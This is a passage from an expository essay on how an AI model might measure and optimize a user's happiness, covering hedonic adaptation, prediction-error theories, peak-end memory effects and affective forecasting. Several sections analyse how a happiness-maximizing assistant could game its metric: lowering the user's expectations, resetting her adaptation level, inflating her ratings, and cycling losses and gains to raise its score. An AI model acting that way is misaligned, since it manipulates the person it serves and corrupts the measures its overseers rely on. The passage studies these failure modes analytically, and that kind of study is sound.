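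Comparison accounted for most of the benefit in these simulations. Expectations, the part of the formula that produces adaptation, added little in a stable world with plenty of food, but they helped when the food moved or was far away. The simulations therefore support only the claim that adaptation helps learners in some environments, though a world where food moves and is hard to find is presumably closer to the one our ancestors lived in.

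The successful agents were less happy, in the sense that their subjective rewards were lower. To some extent this follows from the arithmetic, since subtracting a standard from every reward gives a smaller number. The more interesting result is that very happy agents did badly. With an aspiration level of −0.1, an agent gets +0.1 for standing on a bare square, and will most likely never find the food. In another experiment, the agents chose among ten slot machines whose payoffs kept drifting. The agent that collected the most objective reward had an aspiration level that rose at every step, and its subjective reward kept falling.

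The formula can also go wrong. On the large grid, one agent returned to its starting squares after every meal. Comparison gave those squares such low values that the agent learned to put off eating, taking three steps to reach food that was right next to it. Adding expectations prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life. When all ten slot machines paid nearly the same, the comparing agents earned no more than ordinary ones and were dissatisfied throughout. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the paradox of choice, the idea that having many similar options makes people less content.

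Another weakness is that the ordinary agents explored poorly, mostly by trying new things at random. When the slot machines had clearly different, fixed payoffs, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty scored 4,876, against 4,796 for the best comparing agent, and it needed no aspiration level. It did worse than the comparing agents after the researchers shuffled the payoffs, but it isn't designed for payoffs that change. Dissatisfaction may be a simple substitute for careful exploration rather than something every good learner needs.

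### A scale with a top and a bottom

The economists Rayo and Becker had already proposed another reason for adaptation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as an instrument with limited range and precision that people use to rank possible actions. A brain can produce only so much joy or misery, and a person can't tell two options apart if she expects nearly equal happiness from them.

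Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she notices only differences of a point or more. If the scale has to cover harvests from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, each point stands for 100 pieces, and a tree with 40 seems as good as a tree with 80. If it covers 0 to 100, each point stands for 10 pieces, and she can easily choose between them. The narrow scale works better as long as her harvests stay within it, so the scale has to shift when her harvests do. The pupil adjusts to light for a similar reason.

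Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, the best scale makes the forager as happy as possible whenever her harvest reaches a threshold and as unhappy as possible when it doesn't. As the smallest difference she can notice shrinks toward zero, the threshold approaches the harvest she should expect if she chooses well. In their simplest example, where luck carries over from one period to the next, the threshold is her previous harvest. A forager who always chooses well then beats it only by luck, so on average she is equally happy in every period, however much fruit she collects. If foragers share the same weather, the threshold also depends on her neighbours' harvests, which help separate the effects of her choices from those of the weather.

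This theory about what evolution would favour depends on both limits. If happiness had no upper or lower bound, or if people could perceive arbitrarily small differences, a fixed scale would work as well as one that moves.

Rayo and Becker also ask whether someone who foresees her own adaptation could avoid its effects. If the threshold follows past harvests, she may gain by holding back now so that later harvests feel better. A government could then make people happier in the long run by arranging for their incomes to rise over their lives. But if the threshold follows people's best forecasts, they will already expect the rise, and the policy won't make them happier. Ada's assistant faces the same uncertainty if it improves her life in stages, because the plan may stop working once she expects the next stage.

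### What prediction errors add up to

If happiness consists of prediction errors, a system that wants Ada to be as happy as possible has to ask how large their total can get. Daswani and Leike define happiness at step *t* as

*δₜ* = *rₜ* + *γ*·*V*(*sₜ₊₁*) − *V*(*sₜ*)

where *rₜ* is the reward at that step, *V*(*s*) is the person's estimate of all the reward to come from situation *s*, and *γ* is now a discount factor just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The definition includes news as well as rewards. In one of their examples, a passenger is enjoying a free drink when she hears that the plane's engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but her estimate of the future collapses, so overall she is unhappy.

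Now add up the discounted prediction errors over *T* steps while keeping the estimate *V* fixed:

Σ *γᵗ*·*δₜ* = Σ *γᵗ*·*rₜ* + *γᵀ*·*V*(*s_T*) − *V*(*s₀*)

Each intermediate estimate appears twice, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next, so the two cancel. The term with *γᵀ* goes to zero as *T* grows, provided the estimates stay bounded. This leaves the return the person actually got minus the return she expected at the start.

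For example, Ada sets out for an evening that she expects to be worth 6 points. On the way she hears that an old friend is coming, and her estimate rises to 8, an error of +2. The evening turns out to be worth 7, an error of −1. The errors add up to +1, which is the evening's actual value of 7 minus her original estimate of 6. If the news had raised her estimate to 20, the errors would have been +14 and −13, and the total would still be +1, so hype makes some of the happiness come earlier but doesn't add any.

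Daswani and Leike prove that if a person's estimates are correct, her expected happiness is zero at every step, whatever she does. The only sources of happiness in their theory are luck, which averages out, and pessimism. They point out that an agent with low enough estimates would be happy at every step but wouldn't do anything sensible. They suggest asking instead which environment would make a given learner happy. An AI system optimizing Ada's happiness faces this question, and their theorem implies that no environment will keep her happy on average once she fully understands it.

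Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses the same cancellation to explain how people and machines might choose their goals. His agent picks the goal it expects to yield the largest total of prediction errors, which equals the goal's true value minus the agent's current estimate of it. A goal therefore stops being attractive once the agent knows how to reach it. Gershman thinks such an agent would be hard to corrupt through self-deception. If it made everything rewarding, it would come to expect this and gain nothing, and if it slowed its own learning to stay surprised, it would collect less reward. He also describes a mixed version in which a perfectly predicted good keeps a fraction *α* of its value. The proposal is mostly theoretical so far, and part of his evidence that people work this way is the flawed 1978 study of lottery winners.

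Gershman's safeguards address self-deception, but they don't stop someone else from lowering the agent's expectations. The cancellation holds only while *V* stays fixed. If an assistant persuades Ada halfway through her evening that the rest will be worth 2 points less, and this doesn't strike her as bad news at the time, the total rises by 2 (before discounting) although she receives nothing extra.

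### Ten happiness-months

A simpler model shows what adaptation does to the assistant's budget. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to data. Ada's happiness in a given month is

*h* = *b* + *k*·(*x* − *a*)

where *b* is her baseline, *x* is how good her circumstances are, *a* is her adaptation level, and *k* is how strongly she feels the gap between them. At the end of each month, *a* moves a fraction *λ* of the way toward *x*, so the change in *a* is *λ*·(*x* − *a*).

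This means that *x* − *a* in any month equals that month's change in *a* divided by *λ*. Ada's happiness above baseline is therefore *k*/*λ* times the change in *a*. Over many months the changes in *a* add up to its final value minus its initial value, so

total happiness above baseline = *k*·(final *a* − initial *a*)/*λ*

Suppose the better flat raises *x* permanently from 0 to 1, with *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1. Ada gains 1 point in the first month, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third and so on. The total approaches 10 happiness-months, where one happiness-month is one point above baseline for one month. She gets about 7.2 of these in the first year, and her total is about 10 whether she stays for ten years or fifty. If she later has to move back, her adaptation level returns to 0 and the loss eventually cancels her gain.

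A temporary treat does no better. One month of luxury gives Ada 1 point, but the months that follow are slightly below baseline and eventually cancel the gain. After a year she has lost 0.72 of the point. An optimizer that counts happiness only up to a fixed date would therefore save its treats for the last month, so that most of the loss comes after the date and isn't counted.

To keep Ada one point above baseline, the assistant would have to improve her circumstances by another 0.1 every month. Over ten years, these improvements would add up to 12 times the improvement from the old flat to the new one.

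The results change a lot if adaptation is incomplete. Suppose *a* moves toward 80% of *x* instead of all of it. The part that never fades adds 0.2 a month, or 24 over 120 months, and the part that fades adds 8, for a total of 32. In Gershman's mixed version, this corresponds to an *α* of 0.2.

| Happiness-months from the flat after | Complete adaptation | 80% adaptation | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
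| 3 months | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 120 months | 10 | 32 | 120 |

After three months, the totals under complete and 80% adaptation differ by about 2%, which is too little to detect in any plausible set of ratings from one person. After ten years, they differ by a factor of three, so an assistant choosing between the flat and something else based on the first few months is mostly guessing.

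### What is left to optimize

Over *T* months, Ada's total happiness under complete adaptation is *b*·*T* + *k*·(final *a* − initial *a*)/*λ*. As long as her circumstances stay within some range, the second part can't exceed a fixed limit, however long she lives. A system that looks far enough ahead will find that improving her circumstances hardly matters, and that other changes score better:

- **Raising *b*.** An increase of just 0.1 adds 12 happiness-months over ten years, more than the flat does. Treating chronic pain might have this effect, but so might a drug.
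- **Raising *k*.** If Ada felt every change twice as strongly, the flat would yield 20 instead of 10. She would also feel every loss twice as strongly.
- **Lowering *λ*.** If she adapted half as fast, the flat would again yield about 20. Gratitude exercises might help with this, if they keep people noticing what they have.
- **Resetting *a*.** If something led Ada to compare her flat with the old one again, so that *a* fell from 1 to 0 while she stayed put, she would get another 10. The system could repeat this every few years.
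- **Lowering expectations.** In Rutledge's equation this has a price, because people also enjoy looking forward to things. With the weights that Daswani and Leike quote, expecting 1 less from a gamble costs 0.35 in anticipation and gains 0.8 when the result arrives.
- **Changing the meter.** If the system counts Ada's answers, anything that adds 0.1 to each monthly answer is worth 12 over ten years, the same as a real rise in *b*, even if she feels no different.

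A good friend or doctor would do some of these things, and the model doesn't distinguish those from the sinister ones. All of them change Ada or her answers rather than her circumstances, so an optimizer might drift toward changing the person.

The pull is weaker when adaptation is incomplete. With 80% adaptation, every month in the better flat still adds 0.2, so circumstances matter even over a long horizon. For changes like the large Swedish lottery wins, whose effect on life satisfaction hardly faded in ten years, an optimizer that measured satisfaction would have good reason to keep improving people's circumstances.

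### Taking things away and giving them back

So far Ada has adapted to gains and losses at the same speed, so taking something away and giving it back doesn't change her total happiness score. Suppose instead that she adapts to losses at 0.2 a month and to gains at 0.1 a month. Once she is used to the better flat, the assistant moves her back to the old one. She loses 1/0.2 = 5 happiness-months by the time she has adapted. The assistant then returns her to the better flat, and she gains 1/0.1 = 10 happiness-months as she adapts again. She ends up with the same flat and the same adaptation level as before, but the score has risen by 5, and the assistant can repeat the cycle to raise it further.

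The optimizer doesn't have to wait for her to adapt fully. If it moved her out and back in alternate months for ten years, the total would be about 17 happiness-months above baseline. Leaving her in the better flat the whole time would add nothing more and would double the rent paid for it.

The sign flips if Ada adapts more slowly to losses than to gains. With adaptation rates of 0.1 for losses and 0.2 for gains, each full cycle subtracts 10 happiness-months and adds 5, for a net loss of 5, and ten years of alternating months would leave her about 23 happiness-months below baseline. An optimizer using those rates would have a strong reason to protect what she already has.

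People may also feel losses more intensely than gains, which would make the cycle add less happiness. The cycle raises total happiness when *k*/*λ* is larger for gains than for losses. In one of their analyses, Daswani and Leike weight losses 1.7 times as heavily as gains, using an estimate from Rutledge's participants. With that weighting and the faster adaptation to losses, a cycle subtracts 8.5 and adds 10, so it still raises total happiness slightly. The panel studies suggest that the net effect is usually negative for major life events, since people take longer to get over a partner's death than to get used to a marriage. Nobody has measured how quickly people adapt to gains and losses involving flats, trains and evenings with friends.

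## Happiness as lived and happiness as remembered

The totals for Ada's flat came from adding up how she feels month by month. If the assistant asks her what the first year was like, she will answer from memory instead of doing that sum, and people's memories of an episode depend heavily on a few of its moments and very little on how long it lasted.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this as a conflict between an experiencing self, which feels each moment as it comes, and a remembering self, which looks back on whole episodes and decides what to do next. The two can favour opposite choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the conflict in *Human Compatible* (2019) because it complicates his proposal that machines should learn what people prefer and act on it.

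### Edgeworth's hedonimeter

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined "an ideally perfect instrument, a psychophysical machine" that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. This hedonimeter would draw a curve, and the person's happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and a zero line. Experienced wellbeing is defined as this integral, and researchers who prompt people by phone estimate it from a few points.

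Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what someone has to accept for this kind of sum to be the right score for an episode:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, leaves the value of the episode unchanged.
2. Making a moment feel better never makes the whole episode worse.
3. Replacing one part of the episode with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

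They prove that these conditions hold exactly when the value of an episode is the sum over time of each moment's contribution, which depends only on how that moment feels. The proof does not determine how much more a wonderful moment contributes than a pleasant one. Adding up the ratings themselves requires the further assumption that a one-point increase adds the same value anywhere on the scale.

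A system that adds up Ada's ratings also has to set its zero at the rating that means neither good nor bad, which might be 5. On a scale from 0 to 10, even a miserable hour gets a positive number, so adding up the raw ratings would score every experience higher the longer it lasted.

Economists had largely given up on measuring pleasure and inferred what is good for people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the counterexample of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. Anyone who went by his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

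### An extra half-minute in cold water

Most people can remember pain, but they can still make similar mistakes when choosing. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps slowly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students found the warmer water less painful, but still distinctly unpleasant. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

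The researchers then had the students choose which trial to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more. Among the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points while the water warmed, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. The researchers suspected that using the dial might have drawn attention to particular moments, so they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial.

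Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when choosing. On average they also rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, which contradicts their dial readings. Kahneman and colleagues think the students simply chose the memory they disliked less. They doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water after the first 60 seconds if he could have taken a dry towel instead.

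The effect also occurs with noise. In an experiment that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, people preferred ten seconds of unpleasant noise followed by four seconds of quieter noise to the ten seconds alone. They kept making this kind of choice over ten decisions, so practice didn't help much.

### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. This implies duration neglect, meaning that the length of an episode has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it.

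Suppose a patient rates his discomfort every five minutes during a procedure, and the ratings are 2, 5 and 8. The peak and the end are both 8, so the peak-end rule, which averages them, gives 8. If the procedure continues for another five minutes at a discomfort of 4, the average falls to 6. In an early study, people who saw ratings like these from someone else judged the longer episode much less unpleasant.

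The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a 1996 study by the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman. It covered 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged their total pain. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, colonoscopy patients' later judgments had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end. Their correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.03, though the length varied a lot around its average of 23 minutes.

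The physicians neglected duration too. When the researchers asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers were almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in pain. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid duration neglect by paying observers to rate Ada's evenings instead of asking Ada.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) later tested whether a gentler ending would change patients' memories of the procedure. The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the ordinary group. Afterwards, the extended group rated the total discomfort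 at 4.4 out of 10, and the ordinary group rated it at 4.9.

The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and the pain during them was slightly milder. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 point-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the others. The patients who had the gentler ending therefore had about as much pain as the others but remembered it as milder, whereas most of the students in the cold-water experiment preferred what was clearly more pain.

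The effect on behaviour was weaker still. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors found.

The trial also suggests that duration neglect is better established than the exact peak-end formula. The procedure's length correlated only weakly with patients' later ratings (0.10). But average pain predicted those ratings better (0.56) than either pain at the worst moment (0.44) or pain in the last three minutes (0.33) alone. The peak, end and average rise and fall together in most ordinary episodes, so their effects can be separated only in unusual ones.

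Later research has mostly supported the peak-end rule. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the combined effect of peak and end was large and held up across the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration, its beginning, its least intense moment, and whether it was getting better or worse.

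Kahneman and colleagues saw limits to the peak-end rule. They thought duration would matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people expected, and that a hopeful period might not count for much if it ended in disappointment. Their early experiments also used short episodes in which people were passive and felt either good or bad throughout, so applying the rule to something as different as an evening out or a year in a flat involves some guesswork.

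### Two evenings for Ada

Suppose Ada's assistant can book one of two evenings with friends. One is supper at a friend's house, where she would rate each of the four hours a 6, with 5 as neutral. The other is a concert evening, with an hour in traffic (2), then an hour of her favourite band (9), an hour getting out of the car park (2) and finally a late meal (7). The table also includes a concert evening with two more hours of traffic.

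| Evening | Hourly feelings | Sum | Sum above neutral | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supper | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Concert | 2, 9, 2, 7 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Concert with more traffic | 2, 9, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 24 | −6 | 8 |

An assistant that adds up Ada's feelings books the supper, which scores 24 to the concert's 20. An assistant that predicts her star rating the next morning books the concert, which scores 8 to the supper's 6. The second assistant also has no reason to look for a faster way out of the car park, since the extra two hours in traffic don't change its score. Those two hours raise the concert's raw sum until it equals the supper's. Only the sum above neutral falls when the traffic gets longer.

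The sum depends on what Ada means by a 9. If an hour with her favourite band is worth more than 13, with the other ratings unchanged, the concert has the higher total. The 1997 theorem allows for this, but the assistant would have to ask Ada how much better her best hours are than her good ones, and she may not know.

Adaptation makes the two scores diverge further over time. In the simple model with complete adaptation, Ada's total from the flat keeps rising throughout the first year. But the average of peak and end falls from about 0.9 after three months to 0.66 after twelve, because the flat adds most to her happiness in the first month and less in each month after that. If the peak-end rule holds over periods this long, which nobody has shown, she would remember the flat less fondly over time even while it was still making her happier.

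### The dispute about income

Income became the standard example of how two measures of happiness can give different results. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People's evaluations of their lives rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. Their feelings on the previous day also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

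The survey measured feelings with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment the day before. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, objected that such answers might not capture how people feel. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, and collected more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below.

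Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Their happiness increased with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all, perhaps because money does little to relieve grief or depression. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000.

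The 2010 study missed this because of a ceiling effect. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score on the questions about good feelings, so the questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Ada's assistant would have the same problem if she gave most evenings five stars. It could learn to prevent bad evenings, but making a good evening better wouldn't raise the rating.

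All of these differences are small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that the typical person in a household with $250,000 a year was only about 5 points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person in one with $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. The figures compare people at different incomes, so they can't show how much happier a pay rise would make any one person.

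The joint paper removes much of the contrast that made the 2010 result famous, but it doesn't show that satisfaction and feelings respond equally to everything. Kahneman and Deaton found that income and education were more closely related to how people evaluated their lives, while health, loneliness and caring for a relative were comparatively better predictors of daily feelings. The Swedish lottery study also supports some difference, since its winners were more satisfied for years but barely happier.

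Other evidence is mixed. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), which follows 33 European countries over time, links economic growth to both better feelings and higher life satisfaction. It suggests that crude measures of feeling may explain some of the earlier weak results. An assistant choosing between a better-paid job for Ada and more time with her friends could well get different answers from measuring her daily feelings and her life satisfaction, but part of the difference might come from how it worded its questions.

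### Which self should an AI system serve?

The case for the experiencing self is clearest with pain. The man with amnesia is worse off each time he uses the faulty toaster, whether or not he remembers it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) make a similar point with a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, then the suffering in a course is the sum of the pain from each injection, and a patient who remembers both courses as equally bad has overlooked the pain of the extra two.

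People tend to accept this when someone points it out. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, people who compare descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always choose the short one. They rely on peaks and endings when they judge episodes one at a time, which is also how users rate most things. An assistant that served the remembering self would exploit an oversight that Ada would correct if she noticed it, and it might learn to improve how her evenings end rather than the evenings as a whole.

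On the other side, it seems presumptuous to overrule people about their own lives. In Russell's example, Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi. It would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret hedonimeter readings from each tasting gave Coke a higher total. Memories also affect later choices. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as unbearable may skip the next one and miss an early cancer, so adding a minute of mild discomfort could be well worth it if it brought more people back.

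Russell notes that Kahneman was torn. Kahneman called the cold-water choice a mistake, but he also thought that no theory of wellbeing could ignore what people want. Russell replies that people's preferences needn't follow the sum of their momentary feelings. Mathematicians began adding up rewards because it was convenient, and the later justifications rest on assumptions that needn't be true of people. Harriet might prefer moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, although the first set adds up to 40 and the second to 50.

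This damages the sum less than it seems to. If Harriet values one moment at 40 more than five at 10, the theorem can account for this by giving that moment extra weight. It can't cover someone who goes only by the best moment, a possibility Russell also mentions. But that person would have to be indifferent between one moment at 40 and five moments at 40, and few people would be if they saw the two options together.

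Russell reports that Kahneman also acknowledged that memory and anticipation are crucial to wellbeing. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon picking blackberries, can sustain someone through years of drudgery, and Russell suggests that the remembering self is presumably the better judge of what people will remember. This is a good reason to keep measuring happiness after an event ends, but not to stop adding up happiness moment by moment, because pleasant memories are also moments and a hedonimeter would record them as they occurred. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin explicitly allow an outcome to include both a safari in Kenya and the later slide shows and storytelling.

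Ada's supper is ahead of the concert by 4 points, so the concert would roughly make up the difference if remembering it gave her four hours, spread over the years, at one point above what she would otherwise have felt. That seems quite possible for a band she loves. It would be harder to defend the extra 30 seconds of cold water by later enjoyment of the memory, since nothing the students said suggested that they wanted a nicer one. The concert might also raise Ada's standard and make later suppers seem dull, an effect that neither score for the evening includes.

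So there is a good case for judging an episode by how each moment felt when people will seldom think back on it, as with a visit to the dentist, and for giving memory more weight when they will think back on it often. An assistant would still need to know which kind of episode it is dealing with before it acts, and Ada's rating the next morning would be little help in predicting how often she will think about the episode over the following ten years.

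Deferring to Ada's preferences doesn't settle the matter either, because she may have two that conflict. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to a procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) examines the same problem. Few patients would agree if the doctor explained the plan beforehand. Yet the cold-water results suggest that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. Their choice would be based on experience, but on a memory of it that leaves out how long the pain lasted.

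## Why the welfare effects of actions are hard to forecast

Before it signs the lease, Ada's assistant has to predict how the better flat will affect her, whichever measure of happiness its designers choose. It could ask her how happy she expects to be there. Psychologists call predicting one's own or someone else's feelings affective forecasting. Since the 1990s, they have compared many of these forecasts with how people later felt.

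People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but they often expect it to affect them more than it does. This error is called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), psychologists who did much of the research, report it among students waiting to be assigned to a good or bad dormitory, and among people imagining a break-up and professors imagining a failed promotion.

### Tenure and break-ups

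Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be if they did or didn't get tenure. On a scale from 1 to 7, their predictions for the first five years averaged 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. Among people who had already had their decision, those who had got tenure in the past five years averaged 5.24, and those who had failed to get it averaged 4.71. The professors expected a gap of about 2.5 points, but the actual gap was about 0.5.

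Only seven people in the comparison had recently failed to get tenure, so the real gap could be much larger. Professors who dreaded failure most may also have worked hardest to avoid it, in which case those who failed would tend to be the ones who dreaded it less.

The professors' forecasts for the sixth to tenth years after a failure were about right. They expected to average 4.97, and 13 people whose failure was that long ago averaged 5.23. They knew they would get over it and were wrong mainly about how soon. Misjudging the speed of adaptation can greatly distort a forecast of total happiness. In the simple model in which Ada gets used to a tenth of any remaining improvement each month, the flat is worth about 10 happiness-months in total. She would forecast 12 if she overestimated her pleasure in every month by a fifth, but 20 if she thought she would adapt half as fast as she really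 will.

In another of the studies, 194 students who had never been through a break-up expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months after one. Students who had broken up in the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 of those who never had. Some of the students who had broken up had presumably wanted to end the relationship. But single students predicted quite accurately how happy people in relationships were.

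Gilbert and colleagues describe several reasons people overestimate how long an event will affect their feelings. One is focalism, the tendency to think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. A mother who imagines the years after a child's death doesn't think about her other child's school play. Another is immune neglect. People are good at making the best of bad situations, but they mostly do it without noticing, so they don't expect it to help. Immune neglect should affect only forecasts about bad events. In the first three studies the bias was much larger for bad events than for good ones, though the bad events may have been bigger. People may also imagine their first reaction and then adjust it too little for the passage of time.

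The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) argues that people exaggerate some effects more than others. This can lead them to rank their options incorrectly. Students about to move into dormitories expected the buildings to affect their happiness more than the people in them, although when asked directly they said the people mattered more. The buildings differed a lot and were easy to compare. Ada could make the same mistake, because she can see the difference between two flats in the photographs, while an extra evening with friends is hard to picture.

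People also mispredict how changes in their health will affect them. Kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale within a year, but afterwards reported a gain of 15. Healthy people guessed that their mood would average −0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 if they needed dialysis. Dialysis patients averaged 0.7, and healthy people 0.8. This gap between patients and healthy people is much smaller than the panel studies of disability found, perhaps because those studies measured life satisfaction rather than mood.

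### Did the questions cause the bias?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that some of the forecasting bias came from how psychologists worded their questions. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has lost an election and say how happy they would be "in general". After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking about the election.

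Researchers surveyed 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. When they later asked about happiness in general, John McCain's supporters showed the usual forecasting bias and were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. When they asked how happy the students felt about Barack Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who answered the general forecasting question said they had understood it to be about the election.

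Clearer questions also helped. Students predicted that their general happiness after a disappointing exam grade would be 4.33 out of 9 when they were asked the usual question, and 5.14 when they had first been asked how they would feel about the grade itself.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), mostly to the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues. They objected that it left out studies that contradicted its conclusions and misclassified others. The two sides used much of the same evidence, but for studies that asked people about their feelings toward an event immediately after it, Levine and colleagues calculated an average bias of almost exactly zero, and Wilson and Gilbert calculated half a standard deviation. This group contained only seven studies, so classifying a few of them differently could change the result.

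The most useful evidence in the dispute is a small experiment in the reply by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, with an average forecast of 4.92 out of 9. People who read the story and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. But those who watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating their feelings averaged 2.93.

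People may be good at predicting how they will feel while they are thinking about something. Levine and colleagues accept that people often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt, and their 2012 experiments didn't directly test forecasts of how long feelings last. An assistant trying to improve Ada's experienced wellbeing needs to predict how she will feel on an ordinary Tuesday, when she is mostly thinking about work. Her answer to "how much will you like the flat?" could accurately predict how she will feel when she thinks about the flat, but still be a bad forecast of how she will feel that day.

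The size of the bias in ordinary decisions is also unclear. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, it is too simple to conclude that people generally overestimate their future emotions, since some studies find accurate forecasts or underestimates. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier research often used specific, rare events such as elections. Trains and evenings with friends are common and undramatic, so Ada may forecast them better.

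### How a machine could learn the same mistake

A language model learns about people mainly from what they write. People write about a new flat when they are looking for one and in the week they move in. Hardly anyone writes five years later that they have stopped noticing its natural light. Nobody seems to have counted how much text of each kind there is, but expectations and first impressions very likely far outnumber reports from years afterwards.

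An assistant that learns from Ada herself has a similar problem. If she asks it to find her a brighter flat, her request rests on a forecast that the light will make her happier. Her stated preferences also rest on forecasts, at least for things she hasn't tried, so an assistant that learned them perfectly could learn her mistakes too. Training on approval may add to the problem, since a rater who expects a break-up to hurt for a year will probably prefer a response that matches that expectation.

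But the training text also includes decades of research on adaptation, and today's chatbots can explain the hedonic treadmill. Researchers have barely looked at whether chatbots use this knowledge when they estimate the value of a particular flat.

### What tests of language models have found

Language models are good at judging immediate reactions. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found close agreement between the models' ratings and people's. Models do less well at estimating how satisfied someone is with life as a whole.

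In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four language models predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries from survey information such as their income, health and employment. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had been fitted to other people's answers to the same survey, which probably helped. All the models did especially badly with the least satisfied people, whom an assistant would presumably most want to help.

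The models overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and most of them overestimated the benefit of education. They underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models follow associations in language, and that Western writing heavily emphasizes the misery of unemployment. These errors look a bit like focalism, but the study compared different people at one time and didn't test forecasts of anyone's future.

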